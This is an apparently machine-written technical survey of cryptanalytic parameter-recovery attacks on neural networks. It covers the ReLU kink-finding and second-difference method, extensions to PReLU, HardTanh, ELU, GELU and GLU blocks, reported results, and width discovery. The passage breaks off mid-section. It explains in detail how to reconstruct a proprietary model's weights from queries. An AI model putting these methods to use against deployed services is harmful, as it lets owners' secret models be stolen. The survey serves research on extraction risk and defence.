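# Structural assumptions in parameter-recovery attacks on piecewise-linear neural networks

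## What a parameter-recovery attack does and what it assumes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets. Firms that train a network often keep its parameters secret and sell access through an interface that returns an output for each input a customer sends. In a parameter-recovery attack, the attacker uses only this interface, choosing inputs and calculating the parameters from the outputs, in the better cases to eight decimal places or more.

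*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares recovering a network's weights to a problem cryptographers have studied for decades, recovering a cipher's secret key by feeding the cipher chosen messages. Designers build ciphers, but not neural networks, to withstand such attacks, and the weights of one very common type of network are rather easy to compute if it has the right structure. Each step of the attack relies on some feature of that structure, and the attack stops at that step if the feature is missing.

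### Layers, neurons and kinks

The attacks target fully connected ReLU networks. Such a network takes a list $x$ of $d_0$ numbers and passes it through layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a vector. Between layers sits the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$, which turns every negative entry into zero. With one hidden layer the whole function is

$$f(x)=A^{(2)}\,\sigma\!\left(A^{(1)}x+b^{(1)}\right)+b^{(2)}.$$

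A second hidden layer adds one more matrix, vector and ReLU. Each row of $A^{(1)}$, together with its entry of $b^{(1)}$, is one neuron. The number a neuron computes before the ReLU is its pre-activation, and the neuron is active where that number is positive. If the output is a single number, multiplying out gives a more useful form:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{j=1}^{d_1} v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$, $b_j$ is its bias and $v_j$ its outgoing weight.

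A network's architecture is the number and type of its layers, their widths $d_1, d_2, \dots$, and any constraints on the weights. Its parameters are the trained weights and biases. For example, 784-128-1 denotes an architecture with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. Papers differ in how they count depth, so a network with one hidden layer may be called "two-layer", "depth two" or "1-deep". Counting hidden layers avoids this ambiguity. A network is contractive if no layer is wider than the one before it, and expansive if some layer is wider than the input.

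The ReLU has two linear pieces, so $f$ is piecewise linear. The input space divides into regions, $f$ is a linear function plus a constant inside each one, and its slope jumps at the borders. An input at which some neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero is called a critical point. With one hidden layer, the critical points of neuron $j$ form its critical hyperplane, $w_j\cdot x+b_j=0$. The vector $w_j$ is perpendicular to this hyperplane, so finding the hyperplane determines $w_j$ up to a scalar factor. With more hidden layers, a later neuron's critical set is flat only within each region and bends at the borders.

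### Copying the behaviour is a different job

An attacker who only wants a working product could copy a network more easily by collecting its outputs and training a second network on them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) did this to a network that recognises house numbers. With only 250 of its outputs and a large stock of unlabelled pictures, they trained a substitute with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the original.

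The substitute's weights differ from the original's, though, and its outputs differ more often on inputs unlike ordinary data. The same team measured this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, by training substitutes with the original's random seeds for the starting weights and data order. The only remaining difference was nondeterminism in the graphics processor, yet the substitutes agreed with the original on at most 93.7% of test images and on 65.7% of uniformly random inputs.

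Parameter recovery aims at functional equivalence, meaning the same output on every input. Carlini and colleagues make this measurable by calling two networks $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the set. Matching labels on a test set is a much weaker result, since many different weight settings can produce the same labels. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) computed weight directions using privileged access to the network's internals and then trained on labels. Their two reconstructed image classifiers agreed with the originals on 56.4% and 58.3% of predictions, and they warn against treating any such figure as evidence about the weights.

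### Which weights the outputs determine

Even a perfect attack cannot determine the original weights exactly, because two kinds of change to them leave the network's function the same. The first is reordering the neurons in a hidden layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights and biases. The second is multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$, which has no effect on the output because $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$. An attack therefore succeeds if it finds the weights up to the order of the neurons in each hidden layer and one positive factor per hidden neuron. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows that, for nearly all architectures, the number of independent ways in which the parameters can change the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For a 784-128-1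 network, which has 100,609 parameters including biases, this number is 100,481.

A negative factor is another matter. Flipping a neuron's sign replaces $\sigma(z)$ by $\sigma(-z)$, and the two differ by a straight line, since $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$. Usually the flip changes the function. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that with one hidden layer this identity is the only source of ambiguity beyond the obvious ones, and gave an example with two inputs and three neurons:

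$$-6+\sigma(-1-x_1)+\sigma(-1-x_2)+\sigma(x_1+x_2-2).$$

Flipping all three neurons and changing the constant to $-10$ leaves the function unchanged, because the weight vectors $(1,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ sum to zero and the linear terms introduced by the flips cancel. Random weights avoid such coincidences with probability 1, and a network without them is said to be in general position. This particular coincidence is impossible if the rows of $A^{(1)}$ are linearly independent, a condition that also appears in the attack.

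In deeper networks, there are more ways for a weight to be unrecoverable. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes pairs of neurons in consecutive layers that are never active at the same time. The weight between them never affects the output, so no attack that relies on outputs can find it. The paper's experiments with random networks suggest that such hidden symmetries become more common with depth, and rarer as width and input dimension grow together. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that with two hidden layers, a whole first-layer hyperplane can be undetectable from the outputs, but only if no second-layer neuron is active anywhere along it. The outputs can also fail to determine the architecture. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei,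 2026) gives the example of $\sigma(1-\sigma(1-x))$, with two hidden layers, and $\sigma(x)-\sigma(x-1)$, with one, which are the same function.

Recovery can still be possible. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* shows that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that the network's function determines up to reordering and rescaling of neurons. Phuong and Lampert had earlier studied architectures whose layer widths never increase, in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*.

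### The attack on one hidden layer

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues developed the basic attack in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) while studying services that explain a prediction by returning its gradient, the slope of the output in each input direction. Jagielski and colleagues replaced the gradients with differences between ordinary outputs. Carlini and colleagues then improved the attack's numerical methods and extended it to deeper networks.

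The attacker first picks a random line through the input space, $x(t)=x_0+tu$, and measures the network's output along it. Each neuron's pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the line, so it passes through zero exactly once, unless the line is parallel to that neuron's hyperplane. A long enough line therefore crosses a kink from every neuron. Between kinks the output is straight. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, the interval contains a kink, which the attacker can locate by repeatedly halving the interval.

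Halving is slow, because each extra binary digit of precision costs more queries. Jagielski and colleagues use a shortcut. If exactly one kink lies between $t_1$ and $t_2$, the attacker can extend the two straight pieces until they meet, at

$$t^*=t_1+\frac{y_2-y_1-(t_2-t_1)\,m_2}{m_1-m_2},$$

where $y_1,y_2$ are the outputs and $m_1,m_2$ the slopes at the two ends. One more query at $t^*$ checks the answer. If the output there is not what the two lines predict, the interval contains more than one kink and the attacker splits it.

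Now let $x^*$ be a critical point of neuron $j$, and let $e_i$ be a step of length one along input coordinate $i$. The attacker moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ from $x^*$ in both directions and computes the second difference:

$$f(x^*+\varepsilon e_i)+f(x^*-\varepsilon e_i)-2f(x^*)=\varepsilon\,v_j\,|w_{ji}|.$$

The attack depends on this subtraction. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, no neuron other than $j$ crosses its kink, so each of the others contributes a straight line, whose second difference is zero. In a layer of 128 neurons, 127 cancel. Neuron $j$ contributes nothing on one side of $x^*$ and $\varepsilon\,v_j|w_{ji}|$ on the other.

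The outgoing weight $v_j$ is still unknown but is the same for every coordinate, so dividing the second difference for coordinate $i$ by the one for coordinate $k$ cancels it and leaves $|w_{ji}|/|w_{jk}|$. To learn whether the two weights have the same sign, the attacker steps along $e_i+e_k$. The second difference is then $\varepsilon\,v_j|w_{ji}+w_{jk}|$, which equals the sum of the two earlier second differences if the signs agree and is smaller in magnitude if they don't. Repeating this over all coordinates gives the neuron's signature, which is its weight vector up to an unknown non-zero factor. The bias follows from $w_j\cdot x^*+b_j=0$.

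A small case shows the arithmetic. Take

$$f(x)=1+2\,\sigma(3x_1+4x_2-5)-\sigma(x_1-x_2)$$

and suppose the line search lands on $x^*=(1,\,0.5)$, where the first neuron's pre-activation is zero and the output is 0.5. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, steps along the first coordinate give outputs 1.0 and 0.6, hence a second difference of 0.6. Steps along the second coordinate give 1.4 and 0.4, hence 0.8. The ratio is 4/3. Steps along both coordinates at once give 1.9 and 0.5, and the second difference is 1.4, the sum of the other two, so the signs agree. The signature is $(1,\,4/3)$ with bias $-5/3$, which is the true neuron divided by three.

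The attack must still determine which side of the hyperplane the neuron is active on. The second difference cannot determine this because, as in Ramakrishnan's example, $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$ differ by a linear function and so have the same second difference. Sign recovery needs a direction $u$ that changes neuron $j$'s pre-activation and no other neuron's, so that $w_j\cdot u=1$ and $w_k\cdot u=0$ for every other $k$. In the small case, the direction $(1,1)$ does this, up to scale, because it does not change $x_1-x_2$. The output rises from 0.5 to 1.9 one way and stays at 0.5 the other way, so the neuron is active on the side where the output rises.

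Such a direction exists for every neuron only if the rows of $A^{(1)}$ are linearly independent, which requires $d_1\le d_0$. Jagielski and colleagues had at least 100 more inputs than hidden neurons, so the condition was safe to assume in practice. For layers wider than their input, Carlini and colleagues instead tried all $2^{d_1}$ combinations of signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) later replaced this search with polynomial-time methods.

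Once the attacker knows the hidden layer, they can compute its output for any input. Because $f$ is linear in that output, they can use ordinary least squares to find the remaining $d_1+1$ unknowns, which are the outgoing weights and the constant. In a deeper network, the attacker uses the recovered layer to compute the next layer's inputs and starts again, which Carlini and colleagues call peeling off the layer. Later layers are harder to recover because a kink on the search line may belong to any remaining layer and the attacker can no longer move one coordinate at a time.

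### The six assumptions of 2020

Carlini and colleagues listed six assumptions, some about how the network is built and others about what the attacker can send and read. They believed many of these were not fundamental. In a footnote, they identified the use of ReLU as the only fundamental assumption, because they thought any activation that is not piecewise linear would prevent the attack.

| Assumption | Kind | Where the attack uses it |
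|---|---|---|
| Known architecture | Structural | How many neurons to look for; how many layers remain after each peeling |
| ReLU activations | Structural | Line search and second difference, both of which need straight pieces |
| Scalar output | Structural, minor | Keeps $v_j$ a single number; the attacker can ignore any further outputs |
| Arbitrary real inputs | Access | Long search lines, tiny steps along one coordinate, sign recovery |
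| Complete outputs | Access | Every slope and every second difference |
| 64-bit arithmetic | Arithmetic | Second differences; accuracy of all later layers |

The attack depends on at least two more structural conditions that are not on the list. Sign recovery needs linear independence, which Carlini and colleagues handle in the text by treating contractive and expansive networks separately. The attack also needs general position, because if two neurons share a hyperplane, their kinks coincide and the attack finds only one signature. Milli and colleagues had stated both conditions explicitly, assuming that the rows of the weight matrix are linearly independent and that no two are collinear. More recent lists differ slightly. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) drops the scalar-output requirement, which never mattered much, and explicitly requires the network to be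 fully connected.

The assumption that the attacker can query any real input is stronger than it looks. With such inputs and one hidden layer, nearly every line eventually crosses every neuron's hyperplane, so the attacker can find every neuron. This guarantee fails if the inputs are confined to a box with $p$ allowed values per coordinate, such as the 256 brightness levels of a pixel. Jagielski and colleagues prove that recovering some networks of width $3k$ then takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, because the output of these networks is zero on all but a tiny part of the box.

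With complete outputs, or raw-output access, the attacker sees the full numerical result. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the winning class and can't measure slopes directly from the output. Returning only labels does break the attack by Carlini and colleagues, as they expected. But *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports an attack that works from labels, so raw-output access is not a fundamental requirement.

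The assumption of high-precision arithmetic has been harder to remove. A second difference subtracts nearly equal numbers, and more of the result is lost to rounding as the step $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but $\varepsilon$ has to be small to avoid crossing another neuron's kink. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, which is ample, but a 16-bit number carries only about three, so a second difference of 0.001 on an output near 1 is roughly the size of the rounding error. Errors also grow with depth. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer grew to $10^{-4}$ in the second, enough to prevent recovery of a third, and they had to add a refinement step that reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or better. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) still described the polynomial-time attacks as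 dependent on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on relatively small or simple networks.

### What the 2020 attack recovered

In the best-known result, Carlini and colleagues recovered a 784-128-1 network trained to read handwritten digits. The network has 100,480 weights, not counting biases. The attack took under an hour and used $2^{21.5}$ queries, about three million, or thirty per weight. After they matched the order and scale of the recovered neurons to the original's, the largest error in any weight was $2^{-29.4}$, a little over one billionth. The other networks they attacked were much smaller.

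| Network | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Bound on output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 1 | 25,120 | $2^{19.2}$ | $2^{-27.4}$ | $2^{-30.2}$ |
| 784-128-1 | 1 | 100,480 | $2^{21.5}$ | $2^{-24.7}$ | $2^{-29.4}$ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 2 | 210 | $2^{16.0}$ | $2^{-37.98}$ | $2^{-36}$ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 2 | 620 | $2^{17.1}$ | $2^{-38.7}$ | $2^{-37}$ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 3 | 1,110 | $2^{17.8}$ | $2^{-23.4}$ | $2^{-27.1}$ |
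| 80-40-20-1 | 2 | 4,020 | $2^{18.5}$ | $2^{-40.4}$ | $2^{-39.7}$ |

(For 10-20-20-1 the published count is 420, but the widths give 620.)

On the 784-128-1 network, the earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used $2^{20.2}$ queries and left a largest weight error of $2^{-1.8}$, or about 0.3. Its average precision in the first layer was much better, at 23 bits, but roughly one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and a single bad weight can determine the largest error.

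Carlini and colleagues also extracted copies of some networks that matched the originals to within $2^{-45}$ on all but a billionth of inputs, but they could not align the copies' weights with the true ones. They suspected that two networks could be equivalent in ways other than reordering and rescaling. The hidden symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues described three years later would produce this mismatch.

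The two large networks in the table each have a single hidden layer, and the deepest network has only forty hidden neurons in total. Only 10-20-20-1 is expansive, and its layers have twenty neurons each, so an exhaustive search over signs requires about a million combinations per layer, which is feasible. For a layer of 128 neurons, the search would be infeasible. Exponential-time sign recovery was the obvious obstacle in 2020, but Liu and colleagues report that in practice the signature step was already failing beyond the third layer.

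## Why the attacks need piecewise linearity, and where they no longer do

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues called ReLU the only fundamental assumption of their attack and added that all state-of-the-art models used ReLU or a piecewise-linear generalisation of it. Researchers have since published attacks on networks with at least nine other activation functions, several of them smooth. How much of the 2020 attack still works depends on whether the activation has a kink and whether it becomes linear as its input moves away from zero.

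### What the kink provides

Every ReLU neuron is exactly linear away from its kink, so neurons away from their kinks cancel out of the second difference, and only the neuron at its kink contributes.

A smooth activation curves instead of bending at a point. GELU, for example, is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Its graph looks like ReLU with a rounded corner. For a single neuron $v\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ whose pre-activation is zero, the second difference along coordinate $i$ is

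$$\varepsilon\,v\,|w_i|\ \text{ for ReLU},\qquad \approx\ \varepsilon^2\,v\,\sigma''(0)\,w_i^2\ \text{ for a smooth activation}.$$

For the neuron $2\,\sigma(3x_1+4x_2-5)$ at the point $(1,\,0.5)$, with step $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second differences along $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.06 and 0.08 under ReLU, which gives the correct weight ratio of 4/3. Under GELU they are 0.001436 and 0.002553, and their ratio is 16/9, because each second difference now scales with the square of its weight. Taking the square root gives 4/3 again, so a single smooth neuron is not an obstacle.

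Suppose the network has a second neuron, $-\sigma(x_1-x_2)$, whose pre-activation at this point is 0.5. With ReLU, this neuron is linear around this point, so it cancels out of the second differences. With GELU, it curves too and subtracts about 0.00006 from both second differences, which changes the square root of their ratio from 1.333 to 1.346. A smaller step doesn't help, because both neurons' contributions shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. In a layer of 128 neurons there are 127 such errors. There is also no jump in slope for the line search to find.

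### Leaky ReLU and PReLU

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small fixed number $s$, such as 0.01, where ReLU would replace them with zero. The slope still jumps from $s$ to 1 at zero, so the second difference becomes $\varepsilon\,v\,(1-s)\,|w_i|$. The factor $1-s$ is the same for every coordinate, so it cancels in the ratios along with $v$, and the attacker gets the same signature as before.

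In PReLU (parametric ReLU), training sets a separate $s$ for each neuron, so the attacker must recover one more unknown per hidden neuron. Second differences can't determine $s$, because a PReLU neuron computes $(1-s)\max(z,0)+sz$, and changing $s$ only rescales the kink and changes the linear term $sz$. Second differences cancel the linear term, and the attacker cannot distinguish the rescaling from a change in the outgoing weight.

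PReLU also breaks the 2020 method of sign recovery, which looks for the side of the hyperplane where the output does not change, because with PReLU the output changes on both sides. Suppose both neurons of the example are PReLU neurons, the first with $s=0.25$. A step of $0.1$ along $(1,1)$, the direction that leaves the second neuron unchanged, changes the output by 1.4 one way and by 0.35 the other way. If $s$ is between 0 and 1, the larger change marks the active side. The ratio of the smaller change to the larger is 0.25, which is $s$, so the same measurement gives both the sign and the slope.

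Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, built two methods on this. In one, the attacker takes small random steps on each side of a neuron's critical point, solves a system of linear equations for the slopes there, and directly compares that neuron's two coefficients. This works only if the layer is no wider than the one before it. The attacker also cannot refine $s$ afterwards, and errors in $s$ spoil the recovery of later layers.

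The better method, neuron splitting, treats each PReLU neuron as a pair. Since the activation is $\max(z,0)+s\min(z,0)$, a neuron with outgoing weight $a$ is equivalent to one neuron that passes only positive values, with outgoing weight $a$, and another that passes only negative values, with outgoing weight $sa$. The attacker does not yet determine the neuron's sign and recovers the next layer as if it had twice as many inputs. Only one member of each pair is non-zero at any one critical point, so the attacker must merge results from several critical points of the same next-layer neuron. The ratio of the two weights in a pair is $s$, and the larger weight belongs to the member that passes positive values.

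Because $s$ is now a ratio of ordinary weights, refining the weights also refines $s$. On a 32-16-16-1 network, this cut the largest parameter error from $2^{-4.90}$ (about 0.03) to $2^{-23.96}$, using about an eighth as many queries. With one hidden layer, the two methods were about equally precise because there were no deeper hidden layers for the error to affect.

Chen and colleagues also tried the 2023 polynomial-time sign-recovery method on PReLU networks. The method nudges the input and checks on which side the output tends to move more, but a slope near 1 makes the movement nearly equal on both sides. In a 784-210-210-1 network with all slopes above 0.9, it got 29 of 210 signs wrong in the first hidden layer and 48 in the second. Using 4,000 critical points per neuron instead of 200 made no difference. Neuron splitting got every sign right. But the comparison assumed the attacker already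 knew everything else in the layers up to that point without error, and the networks the complete attack recovered are smaller.

| Network | Training data | Parameters | Queries | Bound on output error | Largest parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-64-1 | Random | 8,385 | $2^{19.34}$ | $2^{-29.55}$ | $2^{-33.79}$ |
| 64-32-32-1 | Random | 3,233 | $2^{18.64}$ | $2^{-23.14}$ | $2^{-27.44}$ |
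| 784-60-1 | Digits 4 and 5 | 47,221 | $2^{22.10}$ | $2^{-29.34}$ | $2^{-32.03}$ |
| 196-20-20-1 | Digits 6 and 7 | 4,421 | $2^{19.35}$ | $2^{-25.57}$ | $2^{-26.13}$ |
| 196-20-10-1 | Digits 8 and 9 | 4,191 | $2^{19.35}$ | $2^{-11.14}$ | $2^{-12.20}$ |

The networks with 196 inputs took digit images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. In networks with the full 784 inputs and two hidden layers, the refinement step failed on some neurons, and the attack could not continue to deeper layers. Chen and colleagues found nothing these neurons had in common. They saw the same failure in large ReLU networks, so PReLU is probably not the cause.

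The attack also works on interfaces that return probabilities. With a single output, the attacker inverts the sigmoid to recover the raw output. With several classes, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between two raw outputs. This difference is the raw output of a network with the same hidden layers and a slightly altered last layer, so the rest of the attack is unchanged.

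If the interface returns only the top $m$ classes, the two ends of a search line may share fewer than two classes, in which case the attacker moves the ends inwards until they share two. For a 32-16-10 network, seeing two classes instead of all ten raised the query count only from $2^{24.54}$ to $2^{24.99}$, and the largest parameter error was still $2^{-33.13}$. For a 20-10-10 network, the attack failed with two classes because it could not reach some of the critical points it needed.

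Chen and colleagues still assume a known architecture, arbitrary inputs and 64-bit arithmetic. They also assume slopes between 0 and 1, and no layer wider than the one before it. Width matters more for PReLU than for ReLU because the attack must solve for roughly twice as many weights at once. At a given critical point, about half the neurons in a ReLU layer are typically switched off, while every PReLU neuron still passes on a signal.

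Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the limit on slopes in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, using a new symmetry they call flip-and-scaling. A PReLU neuron with slope 2 computes the same function as its sign-flipped version with slope 1/2 and an outgoing weight multiplied by $-2$. If slopes can exceed 1, the outputs therefore don't determine a neuron's sign, and the attacker can choose the version with the smaller slope. Their attack needs only labels, and they tested it on several hundred networks with expansive layers.

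### HardTanh, step and ELU

Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, cover ReLU, PReLU, Leaky ReLU, HardTanh, ELU and the step function, with both raw-output and hard-label access. They sort activations into categories and tailor the recovery procedure to each, since the functions have different properties and one procedure would not work for all of them.

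HardTanh clips its input to the range from $-1$ to 1, so each neuron has two kinks, on the parallel hyperplanes $w\cdot x+b=\pm1$. These are $2/\lVert w\rVert$ apart, so an attacker who finds both learns the length of the weight vector, which cannot be recovered from a ReLU network.

The step function jumps from 0 to 1. A network with one hidden layer of step neurons has constant output between jumps, so the attacker learns nothing by comparing slopes. But the attacker can locate each jump by binary search, and $d_0$ points in general position on the same jump surface determine its hyperplane.

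ELU equals $z$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^z-1)$ for negative ones. With the common choice $\alpha=1$, the slope at zero is 1 from both sides, so there is no kink. The second derivative still jumps, from close to 1 just below zero to 0 above it, so the attacker can also tell which side is which. ELU is the only one of the six functions that is not piecewise linear, so it is the only evidence Qi and colleagues offer against the 2020 footnote.

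### Smooth activations with straight tails

GELU and SiLU ($z/(1+e^{-z})$) are infinitely differentiable, so they have no kinks. Far from zero, they are nearly linear, approaching 0 on the negative side and $z$ on the positive side. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) requires the activation to converge to linear behaviour outside a narrow region, a condition that GELU, SiLU, SELU (a rescaled ELU) and the sigmoid all meet. It recovers weights and biases using higher-order derivatives and comparisons between adjacent linear zones.

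The case of one hidden layer shows what each of these measurements can supply. The mixed second derivative of the output is

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_k}=\sum_j v_j\,\sigma''(z_j)\,w_{ji}\,w_{jk},$$

where $z_j$ is the pre-activation of neuron $j$. At an input where only neuron $j$ is in its curved band and every other neuron is on a straight tail, all the other terms are practically zero. What remains is $v_j\,\sigma''(z_j)\,w_{ji}\,w_{jk}$, and dividing one entry by another gives the ratio of two weights. The band does the job of the kink.

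Alternatively, the attacker can compare the gradients in the linear zones on either side of the band. For GELU and SiLU, these gradients differ by $v_j w_j$, up to sign, so one comparison gives the whole signature. This fails for a sigmoid, which is flat on both sides, so the attacker has to use derivatives inside the band.

Asselineau and colleagues report that signatures are easier to recover for several activations than for ReLU. The formulas suggest two reasons. A ReLU attacker must first locate a kink to many digits, whereas with these activations any input well inside a band works, because the band has some thickness. The mixed derivative also gives the relative sign of two weights directly, while a ReLU attacker must take the extra step along both coordinates together.

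Smoothness also removes the scaling ambiguity of ReLU networks, because $\text{GELU}(cz)$ does not equal $c\,\text{GELU}(z)$ in general. Larger weights narrow the band of inputs over which GELU curves, so the outputs determine the scale of the weights.

Recovering a neuron's sign is no easier with GELU or SiLU than with ReLU. All three satisfy $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, so a neuron and its flipped version have identical curvature. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) reports that Asselineau and colleagues call such activations affine-symmetric and analyse the resulting sign ambiguity. With a sigmoid, the attacker does not need the correct sign, because $\sigma(z)=1-\sigma(-z)$ and a wrong sign can be absorbed into the outgoing weight and the constant.

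The main difficulty is numerical precision. The second derivative of GELU drops below $10^{-9}$ only when the pre-activation is about 7 away from zero, and that of SiLU only at about 24. At ordinary inputs, many neurons of a wide layer are therefore in their bands at the same time. The attacker can separate the bands by moving far from the origin, but the outputs there are large, so the attacker has to detect a faint curvature in their last digits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, say that the method of Asselineau and colleagues requires high numerical precision and may recover only a subset of the parameters.

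Zhang and colleagues' own attack again relies on discontinuities, this time from integer overflow. Services that compute on private data often store numbers as fixed-size integers, which wrap around when they overflow. In signed 16-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 32,767 gives $-32{,}768$. This wraparound makes the output jump even if the activation is smooth. By exploiting these jumps, the attack recovered all parameters of networks with smooth activations at much lower precision than earlier work needed.

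### Identifying an undisclosed activation

Asselineau and colleagues also show that an attacker can identify the activation function instead of having to know it beforehand.

The shape of a single neuron's band is enough to identify the activation function. Along a line that crosses the band, the second derivative of the output traces out $\sigma''$, stretched by one unknown factor horizontally and another vertically. Stretching leaves some features recognizable. For GELU and SiLU, $\sigma''$ has a central peak with a dip below zero on each side, and the depth of each dip is 13.5% of the peak's height for GELU and 7.4% for SiLU. For a sigmoid, $\sigma''$ is positive on one side of the centre and negative on the other. For ELU, it has an abrupt edge. ReLU and Leaky ReLU have the same $\sigma''$ up to scale, because they differ only by a rescaling and a straight line, so to tell them apart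 the attacker must compare the slopes on the two sides, as with PReLU.

Qi and colleagues suggest that mixing activation functions in a network may make it more secure. This would complicate an attack built for one activation, but it seems a weak defence if the attacker can isolate neurons, because the same test can identify each neuron's activation separately.

### How much of the 2020 claim survives

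The 2020 footnote is still correct about the original attack by Carlini and colleagues, as the GELU example shows. But Asselineau and colleagues showed that piecewise linearity is not fundamental to recovering parameters, so smoothness does not protect a network. Their attack relies on approximate linearity outside a narrow band instead of exact linearity between kinks.

Some activations fail that weaker condition too. A network with one hidden layer and the activation $z^2$ is a single quadratic polynomial. An attacker can easily copy this polynomial, but if the layer has two or more neurons, many different sets of weights generally produce it, so no attacker can tell which set the owner has.

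Other work recovers weight directions without isolating neurons. Mathematicians had already shown that derivatives of smooth networks reveal their weights. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) turned this into an attack on the feed-forward blocks of small image classifiers with GELU or SiLU. The attack estimates the matrix of second derivatives for several combinations of the block's outputs. Each matrix is a different weighted sum of the same terms $w_j w_j^{\mathsf T}$, one per neuron, so factorising the matrices jointly recovers the weight directions they share.

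With 16 matrices, which took 8,193 queries, the recovered directions had an average cosine similarity to the true directions of 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. A cosine of 0.919 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, which is much less accurate than the ReLU attacks, whose results were correct to eight or more decimal places. Still, after fitting the remaining parameters to further queries, Hasan and Vassilev obtained substitutes that agreed with the original classifiers on more than 92% of predictions. Rounding the outputs or adding noise weakened the attack, but adjusting the step size brought the average similarity back above 0.90.

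Their attacker knows the block's width and activation, and can send arbitrary vectors directly into the block and read its output. An ordinary customer of a prediction service can't send arbitrary vectors directly into the block or read its output.

Shi and Fu attack gated linear units, which many current language models use. Each hidden unit computes $\sigma(w_g\cdot x)\,(w_u\cdot x)$, the product of an activated branch and a linear one. With GELU or SiLU as the gate, the product grows quadratically where the gate is open, so it doesn't approach a linear function and falls outside the networks that Asselineau and colleagues treat.

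Shi and Fu use second derivatives to find candidate gate directions, then compare the outputs at $x$ and $-x$. Half the difference doesn't depend on the signs of the gate vectors, and half the sum depends on them linearly, so the attacker can fit magnitudes first and then solve for the signs. On six layers of a Qwen model in high-precision arithmetic, the median output error was between $3.9\times10^{-8}$ and $8.8\times10^{-6}$. In the lower-precision formats they tested, it rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no run reproduced every stored weight. Like Hasan and Vassilev, they query the block directly, and they describe recovering an inner block's responses from the model's final outputs as unsolved.

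## Finding an unknown width in a network with one hidden layer

The 2020 attack assumes a known architecture. With one hidden layer, the only part of the architecture the attacker cannot see from outside is the width $d_1$, and it is easy to find by counting kinks. On the first coordinate axis, where the input is $(t,0,\dots,0)$, neuron $j$ has pre-activation $w_{j1}t+b_j$. This is zero only at

$$t_j=-\frac{b_j}{w_{j1}}.$$

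If no $w_{j1}$ is zero and no two neurons have the same $t_j$, the axis has exactly $d_1$ kinks. The same holds for any other line that crosses every hyperplane at a separate point.

The count includes only neurons that affect the function separately. If two neurons share a hyperplane, or if one has an outgoing weight of zero, the attacker finds fewer neurons than the owner's network has. A network of the smaller width, with at most an extra linear term, can still compute the same function.

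Early attacks could not handle layers of any width because of a later step, sign recovery.

### Two attacks that need a narrow layer

The algorithm of Milli and colleagues takes the width $d_1$ as an input. Their networks have no biases, so every hyperplane passes through the origin and all the kinks on an axis coincide there. To separate the kinks, they search along a random line that misses the origin. The chance that a given neuron's kink lies further than $l$ from the line's starting point, in units of the line's direction vector, is at most $2/(\pi l)$. They search out to $l=d_1^2$, so with 128 neurons the chance that any kink lies outside this range is at most 0.5%. The algorithm stops after finding $d_1$ kinks. Using the width in this way is not a serious restriction, because an attacker who didn't know $d_1$ could guess it, test the reconstruction on new inputs and double the guess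 after each failure.

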